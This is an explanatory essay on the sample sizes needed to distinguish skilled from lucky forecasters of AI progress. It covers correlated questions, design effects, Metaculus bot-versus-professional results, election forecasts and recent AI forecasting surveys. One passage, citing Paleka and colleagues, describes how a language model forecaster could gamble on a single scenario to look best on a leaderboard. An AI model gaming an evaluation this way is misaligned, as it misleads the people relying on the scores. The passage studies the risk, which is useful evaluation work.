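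With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and what Bosse calls a fairly large difference in performance, the test found a significant difference less than half the time.

The same reasoning as for the Brier score predicts these results. If the noise has a standard deviation of s, the average gap in log score is about s²/12, and the standard deviation of the gap on one question is about s/√6. Over 50 questions, that gives the noisiest forecaster a 7% chance of beating the perfect one, and the forecaster with half the noise a 24% chance. A one-sided test with 80% power would need about 150 questions to tell the noisiest forecaster from the perfect one, and about 590 for the forecaster with half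 the noise.

A reader of Bosse's post asked whether a difference matters if it is too small for 100 questions to reveal. The reply was that being consistently off by ten percentage points matters, and that standard tests struggle to detect even that. Both points can be true. For someone choosing between two advisers who charge the same price, an undetectable difference may not be worth the effort of detecting. Someone deciding whether to trust an adviser over the market has a different problem, because the market price is free to look up.

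*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) took forecasts from a prediction contest and simulated longer contests in which one entrant's probabilities were exactly right. The actual winner would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of winning, and the third-place entrant about 1,024. These figures are for beating every other entrant, which is harder than beating one baseline. According to the article, only forecasting models could supply hundreds of forecasts, because people would find the task too burdensome. A machine adviser on AI could certainly answer that many questions, if enough good ones existed.

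Outside a simulation nobody knows the true chances, so MacKay uses an upper limit. Because 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, the standard deviation of the average gap cannot exceed δ/√n, where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the adviser's forecasts and the baseline's. An analyst can calculate δ as soon as both sets of forecasts are available. In the running example δ is 0.10, and the limit gives about 620 questions, which is enough even if every true chance is 0.50.

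MacKay also gives a rule of thumb that when two forecasters typically differ by 0.10, an average gap of more than 0.02 over 100 questions is strong evidence that one is better. He applied a similar threshold to the prediction contests that his mathematics department at the University of York runs for football tournaments. In 2010 he won by 0.002 over 64 World Cup matches against a colleague who had submitted bookmakers' odds, and he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

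### The rule of 100 questions

A common rule of thumb from the Good Judgment Project is that about 100 questions are enough to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The project's seasons lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions each. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* recommends that anyone with the resources do the same by starting with thousands of forecasters, asking 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and picking the top 2%.

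By the formula, the rule assumes an edge of about a quarter of its standard deviation, the smallest that a one-sided test can detect with 100 questions and 80% power. For an adviser who reports a true chance of 0.80, that means a baseline that is wrong by 20 percentage points. The table of smallest detectable edges likewise shows that 100 questions can reveal an edge of 0.020, twice the running example's 0.010.

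A gap that large is plausible because the project ranked forecasters against ordinary participants, who had joined in the same way and worked under the same conditions. A crowd forecast is much harder to beat than its average member. On Metaculus, the crowd forecast has an average Peer score of 14.8, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, while the adviser in the running example would average only 2.6 against the market. The rule of 100 questions is therefore a poor guide to how many questions it takes to test an adviser against a market price.

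The project also had an easier goal, because it was choosing a group, and a few lucky members do little harm to a group's average. It could then check its choice against the next season's results. Aldous quotes the project's researchers as reporting that superforecasters stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions, which is much better evidence of skill than a single season. Aldous still thinks the assumption that doing well in one tournament is strong evidence of ability "deserves some scrutiny".

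### What real samples could detect

Metaculus has compared professional forecasters with AI systems five times. Ten professionals with excellent records on the platform answer a random selection of the bots' questions, and neither side sees the other's forecasts. Metaculus picks the best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions cannot affect the choice. The first comparison, *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, measured the median forecast of nine bots against the professionals' median.

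The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A negative score means the professionals did better. At a score of −20, the professionals' probability for the actual outcome was about 1.22 times the bots', on a geometric average.

| Period | Shared questions | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Published p-value |
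|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 96 (weighted) | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 100 (before exclusions) | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 93 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| January to April 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 0.247 |

The p-values are not all comparable. Those from 2025 and 2026 come from one-sided tests, while the confidence intervals imply that the two from 2024 are two-sided. One-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.02 for the third quarter of 2024 and about 0.04 for the fourth. The fourth-quarter result, which Metaculus reported as not statistically significant, would then be significant at the 5% level.

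About 100 questions were more than enough to detect a large gap. The interval for the second quarter of 2025 implies a standard deviation of about 42 points per question, so the formula requires only 27 questions if the true gap is 20 points. But a sample of about 100 was too small to show whether bots were improving. Metaculus noted that the intervals for the first four quarters overlap, and that the true score could have been about the same throughout.

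By early 2026 the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points and the standard deviation to about 18. This fits the formula for the edge. As two sets of forecasts converge, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, but the average gap can shrink with the square of that distance. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,300 questions. With 99, the test had 80% power only for gaps of about 4.5 points or more, so the professionals may still be slightly better, or the bots may have caught up. The improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is clearer, at about 19 points, or four times its standard error, though the mix of questions was different and the professionals may also have changed how they work.

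In *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, Metaculus described the t-test it planned to use and warned that most people, including its own staff, had underestimated the noise. Partway through the first tournament, a bot that led the professionals on their shared questions had a 95% interval from −14 to 28. The scores also had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, so Metaculus checked the t-test by resampling the questions many times. The two methods mostly agreed, and the t-test gave slightly wider intervals.

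Small samples have also limited comparisons with markets. AIA Forecaster, in which several AI agents search for news and a supervising model reconciles their forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.1002 on 64 live markets in August 2025. Its developers said that was too few markets to distinguish it from the market consensus. If the standard deviation of its edge was 0.08, as in the running example, the test could reliably detect only an edge of about 0.025 or more. A forecaster with a true edge of 0.01 would have passed about a quarter of the time.

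Even a few hundred questions can leave moderate differences in doubt. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three language models forecast 202 resolved Metaculus questions, then forecast them again after reading each other's forecasts and reasoning. They used every yes-or-no question the tournament offered, so they could not choose the sample size. They calculated afterwards that, with a two-sided test and 80% power, the smallest change in the average log score they could detect ranged from 0.023 to 0.061 across their four set-ups.

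Two of those set-ups show how much the standard deviation matters. Groups of three different models improved their Brier scores by 0.009 when all three had the same background information and by 0.008 when each had different information. The standard deviation of the change was 0.051 with shared information and 0.102 with separate information. The improvement was statistically significant with shared information (p = 0.014) but not with separate information (p = 0.26). The smallest detectable change in Brier score was about 0.010 with shared information and 0.020 with separate information.

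Murphy's best system had an edge of about 0.008 over market prices in a test of 200 questions. If that was its true edge, and the standard deviation was again 0.08, detecting it would take about 620 independent questions, about three times as many as the test had.

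## What happens to that number when questions share a driver?

The figure of 396 questions assumes that the questions are independent, an assumption that AI progress questions can easily break. If companies scale up their models faster than expected in some quarter, the top scores on several benchmarks, the longest time horizon METR reports and spending on chips may all be higher than expected. A common cause like this is a shared driver. A period is a stretch of time, such as a quarter, in which the state of the driver is the same for all the questions.

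Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their significance tests treat every ForecastBench question as independent, which could overstate the evidence that one model is better than another. They expect the effect to be small because their questions come from many unrelated subjects, but that reason doesn't apply to an adviser tested only on AI.

### How one cause makes outcomes correlate

Suppose AI progress in each quarter is equally likely to be fast or slow, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. Each question resolves yes with probability 0.9 in a fast quarter and 0.7 in a slow one. The overall chance is still 0.80, so each question taken alone is the same as in the running example, with the market at 0.70 and the adviser at 0.80.

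Each outcome is now evidence about the pace of the quarter, and so about the other outcomes. If one question resolves no, the chance that the quarter is fast falls from 50% to 25%. The chance of a yes on each of the other questions that quarter then falls from 0.80 to 0.75, which leaves the adviser with no advantage over the market.

Covariance measures this link. The probability that two questions both resolve yes is 0.81 in a fast quarter and 0.49 in a slow one, which averages 0.65. If the questions were independent, it would be 0.80², or 0.64. The difference of 0.01 is the covariance of the two outcomes. Dividing it by the variance of a single outcome, 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, gives a correlation of 0.0625.

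The driver moves each probability up or down by an amount called the swing, and the covariance is the square of the swing. If the swing were 0.20 instead of 0.10, making the probabilities 1.0 and 0.6, the covariance would be 0.04 and the correlation 0.25. The edges in the running example have the same correlation as the outcomes because the adviser's edge is always 0.20 higher when an event happens than when it does not.

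*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a correlation of 0.25 between events. Every event in a contest has the same probability, either 1/4 or 3/4 with equal chance. Before the contest, the best forecast for each event is 1/2. But a forecaster who says 1/2 throughout will look worse than a rival who says 1/4 throughout if the probability was 1/4, or one who says 3/4 throughout if it was 3/4. Even if the contest has hundreds of events, the paper notes that only one underlying event really matters.

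### The design effect

Let σ² be the variance of a single edge and ρ the correlation between any two edges in the same period, and suppose for now that different periods are independent. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. With N questions in a period there are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the period's average edge has a variance of

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = σ²(1 − ρ)/N + σ²ρ

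Averaging over T periods divides this by T:

variance of the average edge = σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Luck on individual questions produces the term with NT in it, which shrinks with every extra question. The shared driver produces σ²ρ/T, which shrinks only with more periods. In the running example, the adviser's edge averages 0.03 in a fast quarter and −0.01 in a slow one. It is negative in slow quarters because the market's 0.70 is exactly right then. Each average is 0.02 from the long-run edge of 0.01, so σ²ρ is 0.02².

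For independent questions the variance would be σ²/(NT). Dependence multiplies it by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, which statisticians call the design effect. Medical researchers use the same formula for trials that assign whole clinics or classes to a treatment, because people in the same group tend to have similar results. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the example of classes of 20 with a correlation of 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so the trial needs almost twice as many people as one that assigns them individually.

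The effective number of questions is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. It equals the actual number divided by the design effect. Suppose the adviser answers 40 questions a quarter and the correlation between them is 0.0625. The design effect is then 1 + 39 × 0.0625 = 3.4375. Even this small correlation matters because 40 questions form 780 pairs. The adviser now needs 396 × 3.4375 ≈ 1,361 questions, which takes about 34 quarters, or eight and a half years.

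An analyst who stopped at 396 questions would have the equivalent of about 115 independent ones. A test that accounted for the dependence would detect the adviser's edge about 38% of the time, instead of 80%.

Ignoring the dependence causes the opposite mistake, which is passing an adviser who has no edge. Suppose an adviser has no edge because the true chance averages 0.75 and swings between 0.85 and 0.65. A test at the 5% level should pass this adviser 5% of the time, but after four quarters of 40 questions each, a test that treats all 160 as independent does so about 18% of the time.

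### The ceiling on what one period can show

Each question added to a quarter helps less than the one before. If a quarter has N questions with correlation ρ between them, they count as N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent questions, which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. With a correlation of 0.0625, the limit is 16.

| Questions per quarter | Effective number per quarter | Quarters needed | Total questions |
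|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 62 | 618 |
| 40 | 11.6 | 34 | 1,361 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 28 | 2,845 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 25 | 25,111 |

However many questions the adviser answers each quarter, the record must cover at least 396 ÷ 16, or about 25 quarters. Going from 40 questions a quarter to 1,000 shortens the record by nine quarters but requires almost 24,000 more questions.

The next table repeats the calculation at 40 questions a quarter for other correlations. These correlations are assumptions, not measurements of AI questions, and were chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

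| Correlation between edges | Chance of yes in a fast or slow quarter | Design effect | Total questions | Quarters needed | Fewest possible quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 in both | 1 | 396 | 10 | no minimum |
| 0.02 | 0.86 or 0.74 | 1.78 | 705 | 18 | 8 |
| 0.0625 | 0.90 or 0.70 | 3.44 | 1,361 | 34 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 or 0.60 | 10.75 | 4,255 | 106 | 99 |

An adviser could therefore need two years or twenty-five, depending on a number that nobody can read off a list of questions.

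For an adviser who always reports the true chance, and always errs on the same side of the market, the minimum has a simple form. The driver's part of the variance is 4d²s², where d is the distance between the market and the true chance and s is the swing. The mean edge is d². Putting these into the formula for the number of questions gives

fewest possible periods = 24.7 × (s/d)²

The number of quarters needed depends on how far the driver moves the probabilities relative to how far the market misses them, not on the true chance itself. In the running example both are 0.10, which gives the 25 quarters. If the market missed by 0.20 and the driver still moved the probabilities by 0.10, about six quarters could be enough.

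Medical trials have the same limit when only a fixed number of clinics can take part. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* gives the example of a trial with 15 clusters, such as clinics, in each arm and a correlation of 0.05. It has at most about a 62% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, however many patients each clinic enrols. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters in each arm and a correlation above 0.079 cannot reach 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. Adding clusters, rather than patients, removes the limit.

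Frongillo and colleagues get a much larger multiplier for contests. They study a rule that picks the winner at random but favours those with better scores, which gives contestants little reason to exaggerate. If each event depends strongly on at most b events, their proof requires b² times as many events as it would if all were independent. For 40 linked questions that is a factor of 1,600, compared with 3.44 from the design effect. The factor is larger because the proof covers every possible pattern of dependence within the group, as well as contestants who misreport their forecasts, while the design effect applies to one simple pattern with a known correlation.

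### Why the direction of disagreement matters

So far the adviser has given a higher probability than the market on every question. An adviser who is sometimes above the market and sometimes below it can need far fewer questions, even when the questions share the same driver.

Write the market's forecast on question i as mᵢ, the adviser's as qᵢ and the outcome as yᵢ. Multiplying out the squares in the edge gives

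edge on question i = mᵢ² − qᵢ² − 2(mᵢ − qᵢ)yᵢ

Only the last part depends on the outcome. The covariance of two edges is therefore

Cov(edgeᵢ, edgeⱼ) = 4(mᵢ − qᵢ)(mⱼ − qⱼ) Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)

If the driver moves both outcomes the same way, Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) is positive. If the adviser is above the market on both questions, or below it on both, the product of the two disagreements is positive and the edges tend to rise and fall together. If the adviser is above the market on one question and below it on the other, the product is negative and one edge tends to rise when the other falls.

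Suppose the market says 0.70 on half of a quarter's questions and 0.90 on the other half, while the true chance and the adviser's forecast are both 0.80 on every question. Where the market says 0.90, the adviser's edge is −0.03 if the event happens and 0.17 if it does not, so it again averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.08. In a fast quarter, the adviser gains an average of 0.03 on the questions where the market was too low and loses an average of 0.01 where it was too high. In a slow quarter, the two figures swap. The quarter's average edge is 0.01 either way, so the shared driver no longer affects it.

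The table shows intermediate cases, with 40 questions a quarter and a correlation of 0.0625 between outcomes.

| Questions above the market | Questions below the market | Design effect | Total questions needed | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 3.44 | 1,361 | 34 |
| 36 | 4 | 2.54 | 1,004 | 25 |
| 30 | 10 | 1.56 | 618 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.94 | 371 | 9 |

In the last row, slightly fewer questions are needed than the 396 for independent ones, because the errors offset each other. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a study of people's preferences between the outputs of AI models, says that dependence between judgments can only reduce the effective sample size. That is true when judgments err together, but not here.

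The cancellation is rarely perfect, because the driver affects some questions more than others. If its swing is 0.10 on the questions where the adviser is above the market and 0.05 on those where the adviser is below, a quarter of the original movement in the average edge remains. Rewording a question does not help, because an adviser who gives 0.80 to an index reaching 160, against a market at 0.70, has made the same bet as one who gives 0.20 to the index staying below 160, against a market at 0.30. The direction of a bet depends on whether it would gain from faster progress.

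An adviser who expects faster progress than the crowd on every question has therefore made nearly the same bet on each one. The adviser may be right that the crowd underestimates the pace, and that would be useful to know. But the evidence for it builds up one quarter at a time, however many questions there are.

Making such a bet also takes no skill. Suppose the market's forecast is 0.80 on every question, which is the best possible forecast, and an adviser who assumes that progress will be fast forecasts 0.90. The adviser's average edge is 0.01 in a fast quarter and −0.03 in a slow one, so the long-run average is −0.01. Yet in a fast quarter, this adviser's average edge equals the long-run edge of the skilled adviser in the running example. With 1,000 questions that quarter, the usual calculation would put the result more than five standard errors above zero.

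*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to a language model. A model forecasting the politics of 2025 from September 2024 faces many questions that depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both results and averages them. A forecaster who treats one result as certain will probably look much better if that candidate wins, and much worse otherwise.

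Paleka and colleagues work through a simplified version with coins. One hidden coin flip decides whether all the later coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. A forecaster who assumes 2/3 has an average log score of 0.64 per coin if the assumption is right and 0.87 if it is wrong, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 1/2 scores 0.69 either way, which is the better average over both cases. But if one competitor assumes 2/3 and another assumes 1/3, one of them will almost certainly finish first given enough coins. Paleka and colleagues had no evidence on whether current models gamble in this way, and they note that models may be too inconsistent to do so.

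Even an adviser who can foresee the pace of AI progress needs several quarters to show it. Suppose the market says 0.80 on every question, while the adviser says 0.90 in fast quarters and 0.70 in slow ones and always gets the pace right. Someone guessing the pace by tossing a coin would match that record over four quarters 6% of the time and over five quarters 3% of the time. The adviser therefore needs at least five quarters to pass a test at the 5% level, even with unlimited questions in each quarter.

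### When the pace carries over between quarters

The calculations so far also assume that quarters are independent. If fast quarters tend to follow fast quarters, neighboring quarters share some of the same luck, and the record contains less information than it would with the same number of independent quarters.

The simplest model of this is first-order autoregression, in which the driver's effect in one quarter has a correlation φ with its effect in the next, φ² with its effect two quarters later, and so on. If fast and slow are the only two states, φ is 2r − 1, where r is the chance that the next quarter has the same pace. A 75% chance of no change gives φ = 0.5. Adding up the covariances over a long record multiplies the driver's part of the variance by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), so that

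variance of the average edge = σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + (σ²ρ/T) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

The luck on individual questions does not carry over, so its contribution to the variance stays the same. The table applies this to 40 questions a quarter with ρ = 0.0625. The values of φ are again assumptions.

| Chance that the next quarter has the same pace | φ | Multiplier | Quarters needed | Fewest possible quarters |
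|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 34 | 25 |
| 62.5% | 0.25 | 1.67 | 51 | 41 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 3 | 83 | 74 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 9 | 232 | 223 |

In a short record the multiplier is a little smaller, because there are fewer distant quarters to correlate with. For eight quarters and φ = 0.5 it is 2.5 instead of 3. For averaging out the driver's effect, two years of results would then count as about three independent quarters.

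Dividing the record into shorter periods barely changes the number of independent periods. If neighbouring quarters have a correlation of 0.5 and the driver's correlation decays at a steady rate over time, neighbouring months have a correlation of about 0.79 and the multiplier for months is about 8.7. The three months in a quarter then count as 3 ÷ 8.7, or about 0.34, independent periods, compared with 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33, when counting by quarters.

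A persistent pace is less of a problem when forecasters adjust for it. The table assumes that the market stays at 0.70 and the adviser at 0.80 every quarter. But if the pace has a 75% chance of staying the same, the true chance of a yes is 0.85 after a fast quarter and 0.75 after a slow one. Suppose the market and the adviser both raise their forecasts by 0.05 after a fast quarter and lower them by 0.05 after a slow one. The adviser's expected edge is still 0.01, and the driver's only remaining effect is a surprise each quarter that neither could have predicted from the previous one. Because these surprises do not carry over, the record then needs to cover about 28 quarters. That is fewer than the 34 for independent quarters because the pace is now partly predictable.

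Good forecasts that respond to the news are therefore much less correlated between periods than the events themselves. This holds only if the adviser makes new forecasts after seeing the previous quarter's results. If the adviser forecasts the next eight quarters on a single day, one mistake about the pace of progress can affect all eight. Paleka and colleagues make a similar point about backtests, in which a model forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. They recommend using several separate periods and moving the forecast date each time, because if only the resolution dates change, the same election or pandemic could affect every set of questions.

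### An example from presidential elections

Forecasts of US presidential elections are an extreme case of this problem. One election gives results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, but polling errors and late swings often affect many states in the same direction. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many elections it would take to learn which forecasters are good. They derive the same variance formula, with states in place of questions and elections in place of quarters.

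The first comparison counts only the national winner. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as the polling site FiveThirtyEight was over four elections, competes with a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster is ahead with probability 37.5%, behind with probability 12.5%, and otherwise tied. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having called more winners. A forecaster who is right 55% of the time needs 559 elections.

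These figures include the pundit's luck as well as the forecaster's. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time has a 95% chance of calling more than half of nine elections correctly, so comparing the forecaster with a fixed standard of 50% would take 36 years instead of 96. But a 95% chance of being ahead is a weaker requirement than the test in the running example. With 5% false alarms and 80% power, telling the forecaster from the coin-tossing pundit would take about 43 elections.

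The researchers compared forecasters on results from individual states. They treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew complete electoral maps from it, so the simulated states moved together as they did in the model. They then compared a forecaster who knew the model's exact probabilities with four real forecasts, three from 2020 and FiveThirtyEight's from 2016. The table shows how many elections it took for the range containing 95% of the simulated differences to exclude zero.

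| Competing forecast | State-level Brier score | State winners called correctly | Error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight, 2016 | 14 | 27 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 | more than 1,000 |
| PredictIt, a prediction market | 22 | 23 | 44 |

Even the shortest of these, 14 elections, spans 56 years and includes 714 state results. So many results are needed partly because the states move together, and partly because both forecasts are close to certain about most states, so their edges there are close to zero, much like those of an adviser who copies the market on most questions. The researchers describe their assumptions as generous, because the simulated elections never change in character and each forecaster makes the same forecasts every time. The simulation treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth, so the results do not show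 that any of the four real forecasts is poor.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who works on The Economist's forecast, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* He agreed that there will never be enough elections to rank reasonable forecasts by accuracy alone. But he rejected the claim that it would take decades to show that forecasts beat a coin toss, because that calculation uses only who won, and forecasters also predict the margin. The model he has in mind for 1984 predicted that Ronald Reagan would win about 60% of the two-party vote, which is much more informative than just naming the winner.

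Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who was right 85% of the time from 1980 onwards could be distinguished from the coin-tossing pundit only in 2028, and that it would take longer with a better-informed pundit. Gelman replied that a better-informed pundit could do as well as the forecast by repeating it, and that his own argument was about margins, not winners. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight suggested using each state's previous vote as a tougher baseline than a coin.

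Gelman's objection is strong against the coin-toss result but weaker against the comparison between good forecasters, where he and the researchers agree. Scoring forecasts on the vote margin removes much of the luck in a narrow win or loss, but a polling error that favours one candidate everywhere still happens only once per election. Similarly, if an adviser forecast the full range of likely benchmark scores instead of answering yes or no, each question would provide more information, but all the scores in a quarter would still depend on the same pace of progress.

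## How strongly do AI progress questions move together?

The number of resolved questions needed to tell skill from luck depends on how correlated the questions are, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of that correlation for AI progress. Past forecasts offer indirect evidence, because if a common cause strongly affects many outcomes, forecasters' errors in the same period should mostly be in the same direction.

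### Four surprises in one tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

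| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress was faster than both groups expected on all four questions. If the results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. But the same language models can raise scores on several of these tests, so a single mistake about how fast the models would improve could explain most of the errors.

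Suppose the superforecasters had thought there was a 10% chance of very fast progress, and that each result had a 70% chance if progress was very fast and a 3% chance otherwise. Each result would then have an overall chance of 9.7%, the same as their actual average, but the chance of all four would be about 1 in 40. The correlation between the results would be 0.46, and the four would count as about 1.7 independent results. The 70% and 3% are invented, and other numbers would give a different answer. We can't tell from the tournament whether the four results represent one surprise, four, or something in between, because we have seen only one course of progress from 2022 to 2025.

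MATH and MMLU had surprised forecasters before. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on these and two other benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reports that the first year's forecasts underestimated progress. Forecasting records that share benchmarks are not separate evidence about the size of the driver. In mid-2022 Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the following summer. According to *Language models surprised us*, the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, one slightly below his median and the other slightly above. This is only two results, but they fit the earlier point that forecasters who adjust to a surprise make less correlated errors afterwards.

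Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. On the four AI results, however, the experts look much more accurate. If the probabilities in the table are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, a gap of 0.24.

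The experts did worse on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected almost twice as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups expected far too much. On these AI and climate questions, experts were more optimistic about their own field's technology than superforecasters were. The experts would have come out ahead on a record of only AI questions and behind on one of only climate technology questions.

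### Surveys and scenarios since 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast AI's best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

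This looks like four years of progress in a few weeks, but part of the surprise could be luck unrelated to the pace of AI progress. The test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so each one adds almost seven percentage points. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

The panel's question about METR's time horizons, asked in April and May 2026, had a similar result. The longest horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. During the survey, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median with more than seven months of the year left. Both of the panel's questions concern software, and both results came early,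 so they could easily share a cause.

The evidence from the AI Digest's 2025 survey is more mixed, because the survey covered several kinds of question over the same year. The table compares its median forecasts with the results, as Epoch AI reported them.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
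| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmarks came out almost exactly at the median forecast, two came out well above it, and one came out below. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified both depend heavily on coding skill, yet the forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. A single driver that moved every benchmark by the same amount would not produce that pattern. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they could imply that the companies' models were dangerous, a mistake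 specific to that benchmark.

The error on revenue was much larger. Only 58% of forecasters' 80% intervals for revenue included the true value, compared with 70% to 87% for the benchmarks. This was partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the year-end figure was about $6.4 billion. But even a forecaster who started from $6.4 billion and tripled it would have reached only $19.2 billion, while the companies' revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

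One event in the same survey does show a single cause affecting more than one question. OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the best known score on FrontierMath and lifted the one on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, but the best score on RE-Bench rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so one piece of news moved many people's errors from too low to too high.

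The AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025 and later graded its own predictions for that year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The separate measures differ widely:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
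- METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory it had originally published, which contained an error.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than a leading company's did in the scenario.
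- Computing power grew mostly as predicted, though the project is very unsure about the size of the largest training run.

The overall figure also depends on how the project weights its predictions. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern computing power. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median 84%. The project prefers to average within each category first, which gives about 65%. This makes sense when several predictions share a cause, because counting them separately would give that cause extra weight.

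During 2025, the project also pushed back its forecast dates for more advanced AI, even though revenue was higher than the scenario had predicted. An adviser can therefore be right about revenue and still expect full automation too early.

### What Metaculus's record allows

Metaculus, which has the longest public record of forecasts on AI, analysed 152 resolved AI questions in 2023. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, its community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207, and a forecast weighted towards people with better records scored 0.182. Metaculus estimated by simulation that a perfectly calibrated community, meaning that events happen as often as it predicts, would score worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The simulation treated every outcome as independent, so luck could move the score more than Metaculus estimated.

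The direction of the errors is more informative. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each result fell within the community's predicted range. Across all the questions together, forecasters showed no sign of expecting too much or too little progress.

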